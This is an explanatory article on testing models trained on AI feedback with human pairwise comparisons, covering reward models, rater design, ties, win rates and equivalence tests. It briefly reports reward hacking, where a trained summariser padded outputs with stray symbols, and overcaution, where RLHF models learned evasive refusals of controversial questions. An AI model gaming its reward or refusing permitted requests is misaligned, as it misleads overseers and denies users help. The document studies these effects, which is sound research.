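# Pairwise human comparisons as a test of models trained on AI feedback

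## AI feedback, pairwise comparison and the claim that one model is better

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. When the answers come from two language models, a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons show which model's answers people tend to prefer. Researchers use this method to test models trained on AI feedback, meaning another AI system's judgements of a model's outputs. If people choose the trained model's answers clearly more often than those of a model without that training, the researchers usually conclude that the AI feedback helped.

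AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) puts the price of one human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, and one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. A team that could not pay for a hundred thousand human judgements can therefore afford that many from a model. To test whether the cheaper judgements produce a good model, researchers go back to people.

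### From imitation to reward

After its first training, on a vast amount of web text, a language model simply continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of a large Llama model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with fragments about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers piece by piece. The result is the supervised baseline, a model that has not yet had any reinforcement learning. Later training starts from this model, and evaluations often measure progress against it.

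In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues first trained a small Google model on posts from the forum Reddit, each with a human-written summary. In one post they quote, the writer has adopted two kittens that caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, and asks whether there is any legal right to a refund of the adoption fee. After supervised training, a model can produce something that looks like a summary of this post, but it has had no direct information about which of two passable summaries a reader would prefer.

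More examples would help only so far, because someone has to write each one, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the next stage collects preference labels. For the kitten post, models wrote two candidate summaries. The longer one includes the agency's disclaimer of liability for vet bills, the Giardia diagnosis two days after the adoption, and the question of how to recover the fee. The shorter one says in two brief sentences that the kittens have a parasite and that the owner would like the agency to pay. A labeller picks one, and the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary go into the dataset together. Lambert stresses that the labeller only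 has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, and that both may be wrong.

A pile of such choices cannot grade a summary that nobody has seen before. For that, developers train a reward model, which takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. They adjust it until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones, usually with a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

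P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the labellers' actual choices. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another, just as the label behind it was meaningful only in comparison with the rejected answer.

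The next step is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs. A copy of the supervised baseline receives a post, such as the kitten post, and writes a new summary, which the reward model scores. An algorithm then changes the copy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring summaries more likely. This process repeats over many thousands of posts. If the labels favoured summaries that include the disclaimer about vet bills, the trained model should start to include similar details, even for posts that no labeller saw.

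The reward model only approximates human judgement, so training can produce text that scores well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. To limit this, many teams subtract a penalty for drifting from the supervised baseline. Lee and colleagues did too, weighting the reward at 0.95 and the penalty at 0.05, but their trained models still often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed the extra symbols before showing the summaries to raters.

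### When a machine supplies the labels

If people choose between the two kitten summaries, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a language model chooses, it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The reward model and the reinforcement learning can stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' statistical description, the probability that an AI system would choose the first answer replaces the probability that a human would, and the result depends on how closely the AI probability matches the human one.

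To label each pair of summaries, Lee and colleagues gave a much larger Google model a page of instructions that defined a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then gave it the post and the two summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They fed the explanation back in, ended the text with "Preferred Summary=", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a 1 or a 2. The label is therefore a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, whereas a human labeller would normally pick one summary. Because the order of two candidates can sway a language model, they ran each pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and averaged the results.

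The labelling model preferred the longer summary of the kitten post, describing it in its explanation as coherent and accurate. The post, as Lee and colleagues print it, mentions only a parasite, and they describe the summary's reference to Giardia as a hallucination, a detail that the summarising model made up. One mistaken label among tens of thousands does little harm, but a consistent preference for summaries with impressive-looking detail would do more, because the reward model would learn that preference and reinforcement learning would then optimise for it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias remains and ends up in the trained model.

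Some versions of RLAIF leave out the reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried having the labelling model grade each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They multiplied each possible grade by its probability, added the products and rescaled the total to lie between −1 and 1. One reason to leave out the reward model is that it learns from summaries written before reinforcement learning begins, and it becomes less reliable as the trained model's writing moves away from them.

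RLAIF replaces people only in choosing between two answers, so a test of AI feedback is a test of that replacement. People still write the instructions for the labelling model, and in the summarising task they also wrote the examples used to train the supervised baseline.

### One trial

In another post in Lee and colleagues' paper, the writer bought a used computer from a friend for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and their mother now wants the computer returned. The supervised baseline's one-sentence summary said that the writer bought a gaming PC without telling their mother, who is angry and wants it sent back. The RLAIF model's summary was several sentences long. It added that part of the money came from a card the family shares and that the mother worries about being cheated, and it ended by asking who is right. It also gave the computer's price as 7,000, roughly the combined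 price of the computer and monitor.

Suppose a rater sees the post with these two summaries side by side and has to choose one. The rater might value the fuller account, notice the wrong price and mark that summary down, or just like a short summary. The result is a single vote that does not record the rater's reason.

The post used in the trial should be held out from training, since otherwise the trained model might do well only on material it had trained on. Lee and colleagues took their evaluation prompts from portions of the datasets that they had not used for training or any other evaluation. The rater should also not know which model wrote which summary, because people may favour the newer system or the one their employer built. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators compared responses from a model before and after reinforcement learning,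 and saw only the user's prompt and two texts headed "Response A" and "Response B".

The researchers showed the same annotators the two responses in an order randomised for each example. Some people favour whichever response they read first, and fatigue may strengthen this bias. Randomising the order spreads the bias across both models without removing it, so neither model should benefit over many trials. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), in which raters scored answers one at a time, also addressed order and fatigue, using a balanced Latin square to spread the items evenly over early and late positions.

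Hiding the models' names has limits, because a rater who has seen fifty pairs may well notice that one model always writes more, a difference the interface cannot hide.

Studies differ in how they collect human preferences. Reviewers in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) judged instruction following and writing quality separately, each time choosing among five options from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better". Lee and colleagues had raters rank several models' answers without ties, then derived the pairwise results from the rankings. These rankings allowed two comparisons that are easily confused: the RLAIF model against the supervised baseline, which tests whether the extra training helped at all, and the RLAIF model against an RLHF model, which tests whether machine labels did as well as human ones.

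### Why people do the judging

Training on AI feedback saves money on human judgement, but there is still reason to pay people to evaluate the trained model. A model trained to score well with an AI labeller will probably score well with that labeller or a similar one, so a high score from the same source mostly confirms that the training did what it was set up to do. If the labeller scores invented detail too highly, the model will have learned to produce it and will get high scores for it again. Researchers often use LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters, when money or time is short. But Liu and colleagues still describe human evaluation as the gold standard, and Lee and colleagues hold that the usefulness of a reward model ultimately shows when people evaluate the model trained with it.

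Another, simpler reason to test these models with human comparisons is that the AI labels were supposed to approximate what people would choose.

Human raters are only partly independent of the machine they are checking. The AI labeller learned from human writing, and its instructions in Lee and colleagues' study resembled those that human raters normally get, so both may be misled by the same things. Raters are unnecessary for some tasks, because a program can check the answers to many mathematical problems and run code to see whether it works. Human comparison is most useful for summaries, advice and conversation, where no such check exists.

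### Four premises

Suppose the votes are in and most of them favour model A, the one trained on AI feedback. To get from there to "AI feedback made the model better", a researcher needs four premises:

1. These raters preferred model A's answers.
2. Other raters, on other prompts, would prefer them too.
3. The preferred answers are better in the sense that matters.
4. The AI feedback caused the difference.

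In an invented example, a company builds a kitchen assistant. Model B is its supervised baseline, and model A was also trained on AI feedback. Thirty raters compare the two models' answers to 200 questions, with one vote per question, and A wins 130 of the 200 votes.

If the web page always put A on the left, and raters in a hurry clicked on the left, then the 130 votes for A are not good evidence that anybody preferred it, and even the first premise is in doubt.

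The first premise can hold while the second fails. Suppose the company had randomised the order and the raters really did prefer A, but they all came from a baking forum and all the questions were about bread and cakes. A's long explanations suited them. A parent with ten minutes to make dinner would prefer B's two lines, and most of the company's customers are in that position.

Suppose instead that both beginners and experts prefer A, for every sort of kitchen question. One common question is how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A answers with a warm, well-organised paragraph that ends by allowing two weeks, while B answers "a few days at most". People everywhere pick A, and some of them will make themselves ill. The third premise would still hold if the company only wanted answers that are pleasant to read, but it presumably wanted safe ones.

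Finally, suppose that A's answers are correct and more useful as well, but that A also trained on a thousand recipes written by chefs and B did not. A is the better model, on the right measure and for the right people, but only the fourth premise fails, because the AI feedback may have contributed nothing.

The company could collect ten times as many votes and still not find out about the rice or the recipes. For the rice, it needs someone who knows about food safety, and for the recipes, it has to train another model with the chefs' material but without the AI feedback.

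## What raters are asked to judge

In the kitchen example, raters chose model A's answer in 130 of 200 comparisons, but the example didn't specify what question they were answering. If the page said "Which answer is better?", a rater reading the two replies about leftover rice could pick A because it was friendly and well organised. If it said "Which answer would you trust if you were feeding a child?", the same rater might object to the two weeks in A's reply and pick B. Since a rater could honestly vote either way depending on the question, a win rate is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the question and format used.

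### The quality named in the question

Changing the question can change the result a lot, even when the raters, prompts and answers stay the same. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that answers a query by building a small interactive web page, such as a piano practice tool, instead of writing text. Three annotators compared each page with an ordinary chat answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, across 100 queries. They chose a winner or a tie on seven qualities and then overall, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The web page won 54% of the queries on task efficiency and 80% on aesthetic appeal, while the chat answer won 41% and 13%.

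Annotators preferred the web page overall, 69% to 30%. Its share was higher on only two of the seven named qualities, looks and satisfaction with the experience. Its average across all seven was 62%, so annotators evidently did not weigh them equally in their overall judgment.

A question can also leave out a quality that readers of the result would assume was judged. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared responses to programming requests, each shown with a description of the intended user. The researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion and asked which response served that user better, so a program that does not run could win. This made sense for a study of how it feels to use a model, but the votes are not evidence of programming ability.

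*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study of 28 models, asked 23,404 participants to judge four named qualities and pick an overall winner. Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium came second on how smoothly it interacted but twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Participants could also declare a tie, and did so in 10% of comparisons when picking an overall winner and 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety.

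Petrova and colleagues suggest that there may be many ties because the models are about equally safe, or because an ordinary conversation gives raters nothing to judge safety by. Participants chose their own topics, and most were looking for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking. Few such conversations give a model the chance to do something dangerous. This matters for AI feedback because developers often use it to make a model safer. A real improvement in safety could go unnoticed in such a test, and a high overall win rate would not show that safety had improved.

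Asking raters which response is better overall suits the claim that people would choose the model, since each rater decides what counts. If the AI labeller was told to favour one quality, asking raters about that quality tests more directly whether the training worked.

### Choosing, ranking and scoring

Raters can choose between two answers, rank several, or score each one separately. Lee and colleagues collected rankings. One advantage of ranking is that a rater who orders four answers to one post produces six pairwise results after reading the post once. These results aren't independent, because a rater who misunderstood the post carries the misunderstanding into all six. A ranking also can't record circular preferences, while a rater comparing answers two at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

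Scoring has an advantage over the other formats because two bad answers can both get low marks, whereas a choice between them still produces a winner. But *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research showing that people are less reliable at placing a thing on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. In the paper's own study of chatbots, scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so the researchers had to collect scores for all the chatbots at the same time to keep the comparison fair.

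Scores can also be too coarse to separate answers that a judge can tell apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports this for GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, about two thirds of pairs tied. When the researchers showed it both answers side by side and asked which was better, it declared a tie in 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. Where its scores had tied but the study's reference labels favoured one answer, it picked that answer in the side-by-side comparison 78.5% of the time.

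The most direct evidence on how human raters' choices compare with their scores comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). Annotators scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately compared the same answers in pairs (which the paper calls "rankings"), with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, counting a 5 against a 4 as a win. These preferences matched the direct choices on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

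That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when the scale has only seven points. The formats produced opposite winners in about 14% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the format matters when AI feedback is being tested. They collected scores and pairwise choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and trained one reward model on each. The supervised baseline, a small model called Alpaca-7B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, without any reinforcement learning. This made two systems, one based on AI scores and the other on AI choices. People compared each system's answers, and randomly picked answers from the baseline, with an older OpenAI model's answers to 553 new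 prompts.

When people chose between two answers, the baseline won 33.9% of comparisons, the system built on scores won 39.2% (a gain of 5.3 percentage points), and the system built on choices won 45.1% (a gain of 11.2 points). When people scored each answer alone, the system built on scores gained 5 points over the baseline and the system built on choices gained 4.3. Each system gained more than the other in the format that had produced its feedback, and the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging.

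A lead of 0.7 points over 553 prompts could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that scoring favours the system built on scores. The evidence that choosing favours the system built on choices is stronger, because that system's lead of almost six points disappeared when raters scored instead. Both systems beat the baseline in both formats, so the conclusion that AI feedback helped does not depend on the format, but the size of the gain does. For the system built on choices, the gain was 11 points when raters chose and 4 when they scored. When a model is trained on an AI system's pairwise choices, testing it with people's pairwise choices may therefore make the gain look largest.

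It is less clear why the formats diverge. The pairs on which they disagreed were closer in quality, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters choosing between close answers judge them by one quality they favour, such as accuracy. Their abstract describes raters who scored dense answers highly but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. In an example in the body of the paper, however, the dense answer won the direct comparison but lost marks when scored alone.

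Ratings and pairwise choices sometimes agree. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), one group of participants rated answers, and a new group then chose between pairs of those answers. In line with the earlier ratings, the second group preferred the answer that took account of what the user had implied, not just literally written, in 67.6% of 290 choices. But the researchers had selected the pairs after seeing the ratings, and they warn that the figure does not estimate preference over the full set of prompts.

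### When raters may call a tie

If raters must always choose, someone who sees no difference has to choose some other way, perhaps at random, by position on the screen or by the length of the text. A tie option lets such a rater report no difference, but it also lets a tired rater avoid comparing the texts carefully.

A model used as a judge can call too many ties. In *GenArena* (2026), a model compared pairs of generated images for which people had already recorded their preferences. On pairs where people preferred one image, the model agreed with them 54.9% of the time when it was allowed to call a tie and 83.9% when it had to choose. Evidently it had often called a tie when it could detect a difference. The experiment did not test whether people also call too many ties. For harmlessness, at least, they often have good reason to call answers equal. Lee and colleagues had raters judge the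 harmlessness of each answer separately because so many were equally safe.

Evidence is mixed on whether a large number of ties means that two models are about equally good. Most of it comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors send a query to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes between them. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs whose decisive votes were nearly balanced, which supports treating frequent ties as a sign of similar quality.

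*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that a draw means the two models are equally good. In three datasets from the same website, 30–40% of votes were draws, and the gap between the two models' overall ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. The query mattered more. A language model rated 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Rating systems also predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored draws.

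The two analyses could both be right, because one defines closeness by the votes between two particular models and the other by the distance between their overall ratings. Tang and colleagues' result is a practical warning for anyone running a comparison. If many of the 200 kitchen questions are like "How many grams are in an ounce?", both models will get them right and many votes will be ties, even if one model is far better at harder questions.

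Researchers also have to decide how to handle ties when they calculate the win rate. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 45 prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 call a tie. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 56%. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives 55%. Counting only outright wins gives 45%, which looks like a defeat unless the reader knows that B got 35%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared methods like these, including one that counted every tie against the first model.

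Raters can also be asked to show how strongly they prefer a response on a graded scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters did this, and the researchers excluded every comparison with the weakest available preference from their training data. This removes many near-random choices, but the remaining comparisons are the easier ones to judge.

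### Written prompts and live conversations

So far, raters have mostly compared single answers to a prompt that someone else wrote. Fixed prompts let researchers give every model the same test and reuse it for new models, but they cannot show how a model behaves when the user objects, asks for clarification or changes the subject.

In a live conversation, the rater writes the human side. This is closer to normal use, but the two conversations may soon diverge. If one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the natural follow-up questions will differ. To deal with this, Petrova and colleagues gave participants a single text box that sent each message to both models. After at least three messages, participants voted on the conversations as a whole. With this method, however, a follow-up prompted by one model's reply may fit the other conversation badly.

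Raters can instead vote at every turn. The rater sees two candidate replies and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply. Smith and colleagues compared this format with four other formats, using four chatbots that are tiny by present standards. They expected BlenderBot3B to be the best. The other three were the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and a model of the same size that had not been trained on dialogue data. Every conversation began with "Hi!" and ran for six turns on each side.

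The table gives BlenderBot3B's win rates when the question was about preference. For the two formats in which raters saw one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew ratings of the two models at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher.

| What raters did | Against shorter replies | Against a smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
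| Chose between two finished conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Chose between two conversations that each chatbot had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marked each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scored one chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Raters easily noticed the difference in length when they compared chatbots side by side, but barely noticed it when they saw one chatbot at a time. The lack of dialogue training showed most clearly when raters judged each turn. Smith and colleagues think a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who has just written the previous message than to someone reading a finished conversation. No format separated the larger model from the smaller one very well.

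Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive format, which is reasonable only if BlenderBot3B was better. In the first column, raters may simply like longer replies and need to see both to notice which is longer. If AI feedback has taught a model to write more, as the RLAIF model did in the summary about the gaming PC, a side-by-side test would probably show a larger gain than separate scores would. The samples were also small. The turn-by-turn format averaged 231 votes, or fewer than forty conversations, so the differences in the middle column mean little.

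Even the 93% depends on how votes are counted. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot3B won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. Counting every vote equally gives 80% for the same raters and replies. The first turn is mostly greetings, and BlenderBot3B did very badly on it against the smaller model, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

Raters who judge a conversation only at the end may give too much weight to how it ended. In Smith and colleagues' data, marks for later replies tracked the final score more closely than marks for earlier ones, which suggests that raters remembered the last few exchanges best. A model that starts well and then repeats itself could therefore do worse on a final verdict than on a tally of the marks for each reply.

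The wording of the question mattered more in some formats than in others. When workers chose between replies at each turn, it made fairly little difference whether they were asked for the one they preferred, the more human one or the more interesting one. When raters compared finished conversations with people, they chose BlenderBot3B over the model without dialogue training in 70% of cases when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" but in only 54% when asked "Which speaker sounds more human?" When raters judged single replies and saw all three questions together, they called 70% of BlenderBot3B's replies human-like and 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions together helped raters distinguish between them.

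### The Constitutional AI evaluation

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave RLAIF its name in a December 2022 paper. They used live conversations in which raters voted at every turn, and they changed the raters' instructions between training and testing. They wanted a model that was helpful but would not assist with harmful requests. They kept human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, a language model chose one response from each pair, guided each time by one of sixteen written principles, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

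The researchers compared the resulting models with two kinds of RLHF model, one trained only on human labels for helpfulness and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation, so every conversation was different. At each step, two different models replied and the worker chose one of the replies. Helpfulness and harmlessness were tested separately, with 10,274 and 8,135 comparisons respectively. The tests covered 24 snapshots, which are saved versions of the models at different sizes and stages of training. On average, each snapshot appeared in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons. From the workers' choices, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, scores whose differences translate into expected win rates.

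Raters judged the models trained on AI feedback to be significantly more harmless than both kinds of RLHF model, and not much less helpful. The group's earlier work helps explain what "more harmless" meant to the raters.

The harmlessness labels for the RLHF models came from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The crowdworkers were red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reproduces instructions of this kind, which told workers to "make the AI behave badly". At each step, the crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues' later paper describes the instruction as picking the more harmless reply, and mentions the reversed question in a footnote as another possible cause of what followed.

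Neither wording of the instruction gave workers a reason to mark down an evasive answer. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. One model replies "I can't answer that". Another also declines, but explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. Both replies are harmless, and the first is the safer of the two. Workers rewarded evasive replies, and the model trained on their labels learned to give them. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

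For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that was not evasive and explained the harm. The second wifi reply would now win. The instruction applies only to ties, but ties may be common between two well-behaved models, so it could decide a large share of the votes.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the change lowered the harmlessness score of the RLHF model trained on both kinds of label, which was often evasive, and raised that of the RLHF model trained only to be helpful. This would explain why the two models' harmlessness scores were much closer than in the earlier paper. The change may also explain why the first model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of its training. The researchers think that the model was becoming more evasive and that raters were following their instructions in marking it down.

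A second measurement in the same paper supports this explanation. In a separate red-teaming project, each worker had talked to a single model and then rated, from 0 to 4, how successfully they had made it say something harmful. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to responses to 64 prompts. By this measure, the RLHF model trained on both kinds of label became less harmful as training went on, even though its results in the pairwise comparisons got worse. The predicted ratings deserve some caution because they came from a model imitating human judges, but they measured only harm and did not penalize evasion.

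This weakens the comparison between human and AI feedback. The human harmlessness labels were collected under the old wording, which did not penalize evasion, so the RLHF model was trained to meet one standard and tested on another. The new method, by contrast, had avoiding evasiveness as one of its stated aims. Some of the AI-feedback models' lead may come from this mismatch rather than from any advantage of machine labels, but the paper does not show how much. To find out, the researchers could have repeated some comparisons with the old wording, or collected new human labels with the new wording and trained an RLHF model on those.

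The raters also changed, from workers found mostly through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two online marketplaces for paid work, to workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI. Differences between the old and new scores could therefore come from the raters as well as the wording. In the new tests, the same pool of workers judged all the models, but the RLHF models had learned from the earlier workers' preferences.

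The comparison between the AI-feedback models and their own supervised baseline is less vulnerable to this problem. The baseline was trained on responses that a model had criticised and rewritten to remove harmful content, and these were rarely evasive. The same raters, following the same instructions, judged both the baseline and the models trained further on AI feedback, and neither was trained on the old harmlessness labels. The raters still judged the models with the further training to be significantly more harmless.

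## The win rate, its margin of error and its adjustment for length

In the kitchen example, raters chose model A's answer in 130 of 200 comparisons, a win rate of 65%. If the company ran the test again with new questions and raters, it would probably get a different figure, perhaps 61% or 68%. The company wants to know the win rate it would get from an unlimited number of votes, and 65% is an estimate of that.

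Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, formally define this underlying win rate as the probability that a rater would prefer the first model's answer to the second's, averaged over the prompts of interest and all the answers the models might write. It therefore depends on the prompts, the raters and the rival model. In the 2023 version of Lee and colleagues' paper, for example, raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries 71% of the time over the supervised baseline's, 79% over those written by the original Reddit posters, and 50% over an RLHF model's.

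### The margin of error

For a win rate p from n independent votes, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For 130 wins in 200 votes, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 58.4% to 71.6%. Across many such tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate.

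Researchers usually compare the win rate with 50%, the value expected if raters have no overall preference between the two models. The assumption of no preference, which researchers try to rule out, is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For the kitchen assistant, it is below 1 in 10,000. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which is nearly the same as 50% lying outside the 95% interval.

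Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. Near a 50% win rate, the margin is about 10 points with 100 votes and 5 points with 400. The formula assumes that votes are independent, but three people judging the same pair of answers provide less information than three people judging different pairs. It also allows only for chance, not for design flaws such as always showing A on the left.

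### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues used win rates to test whether AI labels can replace human ones. In the published version of their paper, they compared an RLAIF model, an RLHF model and a supervised baseline on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and holding a harmless one.

The human evaluation used about 2,000 rating instances, each consisting of one post or conversation and several models' responses to it. Three raters judged each instance, and the win rates on the summarising and helpfulness tasks come from their rankings. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. It was between 0.6 and 0.7 in different rating sessions, which they considered reasonable.

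On summaries, the RLAIF model beat the baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF model beat it 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, RLAIF won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. The 2,000 instances cover all the experiments, so each comparison uses fewer. Even with 500 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval for 63% would run from about 59% to 67%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains over the baseline.

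For the third task, raters marked each response separately as harmful or harmless. They called 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Each figure rates one model on its own, so 50% doesn't indicate a tie as it would in a win rate, and the models are compared by the difference between their figures. If each model had 500 independent ratings, the 12-point gap between RLAIF and RLHF would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

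This is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better than human ones. But a yes-or-no verdict on harm doesn't penalise evasive replies, and neither did Anthropic's original harmlessness labels. In one of the two worked examples in the labelling model's instructions, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful reply is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" A model trained on such labels may learn to be evasive.

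The labelling model in the main experiments was much larger than the model being trained, so the gains might have depended on the labeller being more capable. To test this, Lee and colleagues used a labelling model of the same size as the trained one. On summary pairs where people had stated a fairly confident preference, the small labeller agreed with them 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the small labeller chose the summary in the same position in 56% of pairs. Averaging over both orders would have cancelled much of that bias. The model trained on the small labeller's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time.

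Direct RLAIF, which uses no reward model, beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons and the same-size version in 60%.

Two further experiments varied the labels. In the first, the researchers trained two RLAIF models that differed only in the labeller's instructions. A brief instruction produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and a detailed one that also asked for an explanation raised this to 78.0%. Raters preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, significantly different from 50%. That is a large effect for two points of label agreement, and the researchers warn against generalising from a single limited experiment. In the second experiment, they trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summariser won 71% of comparisons with the baseline, against 74% for one trained on human labels alone, so adding AI labels brought no visible benefit.

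### Equal, or not shown to differ

Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract, from the direct comparison on summaries, that people prefer RLAIF and RLHF "at equal rates". In the 2023 version, which used 1,200 ratings, they also tested the gap between the two models' win rates over the baseline, 71% and 73%, and got a p-value of 0.25. If the two models did equally well against the baseline, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a quarter of such studies. The result is weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence of equality, because a small enough study would fail to find a significant gap even between very different models.

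With 500 independent votes, the 95% interval for the 52% win rate on helpful dialogue would run from about 47.6% to 56.4%. That range includes 50%, so the result would not be statistically significant. It also includes 48%, a slight disadvantage for AI labels, and 56%, a clear advantage.

To argue that two models are practically equal, researchers can use an equivalence test. Before collecting votes, they choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. If they choose 5 points on either side of 50%, they test two null hypotheses, that the true win rate is at most 45% and that it is at least 55%. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true win rate lies between 45% and 55%.

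A simple way to run this procedure, known as two one-sided tests (TOST), is to calculate a 90% interval, using 1.645 in the formula instead of 1.96, and check whether all of it falls inside the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because a study with too few votes gets a wide interval and fails the test.

If each result came from 500 independent votes, the 50% win rate for summaries would have a 90% interval of about 46.3% to 53.7%, which supports equality to within 5 points. The 52% win rate for dialogue would have an interval of about 48.3% to 55.7%, which extends slightly beyond that margin. Neither win rate would be significantly different from 50%.

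*TextSeal* (2026) applied an equivalence test to human pairwise votes. The researchers wanted to show that their watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's text, did not make answers worse. Three annotators compared watermarked and ordinary answers to each of 6,000 questions in five languages, and the majority verdict counted. Watermarked answers won 643 times and ordinary ones 620 times, with 4,737 ties. The researchers set an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points for the difference between the two shares of wins, counting ties in the total. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, well within the margin.

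The Arabic test had too few votes to show either a difference or the lack of one. Watermarked answers won 201 of 1,000 comparisons and lost 181, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.33). But they also failed the equivalence test (p = 0.06), because the interval extended slightly beyond 5 points.

The many ties also made the margin more generous than it may sound. Five percentage points of 6,000 comparisons is 300 votes, but only 1,263 votes were decisive, so the watermark could have lost those by roughly 62% to 38% and only just reached the margin. That may be acceptable if most people notice no difference, but readers need to know how the researchers counted ties to judge what "equivalent" means.

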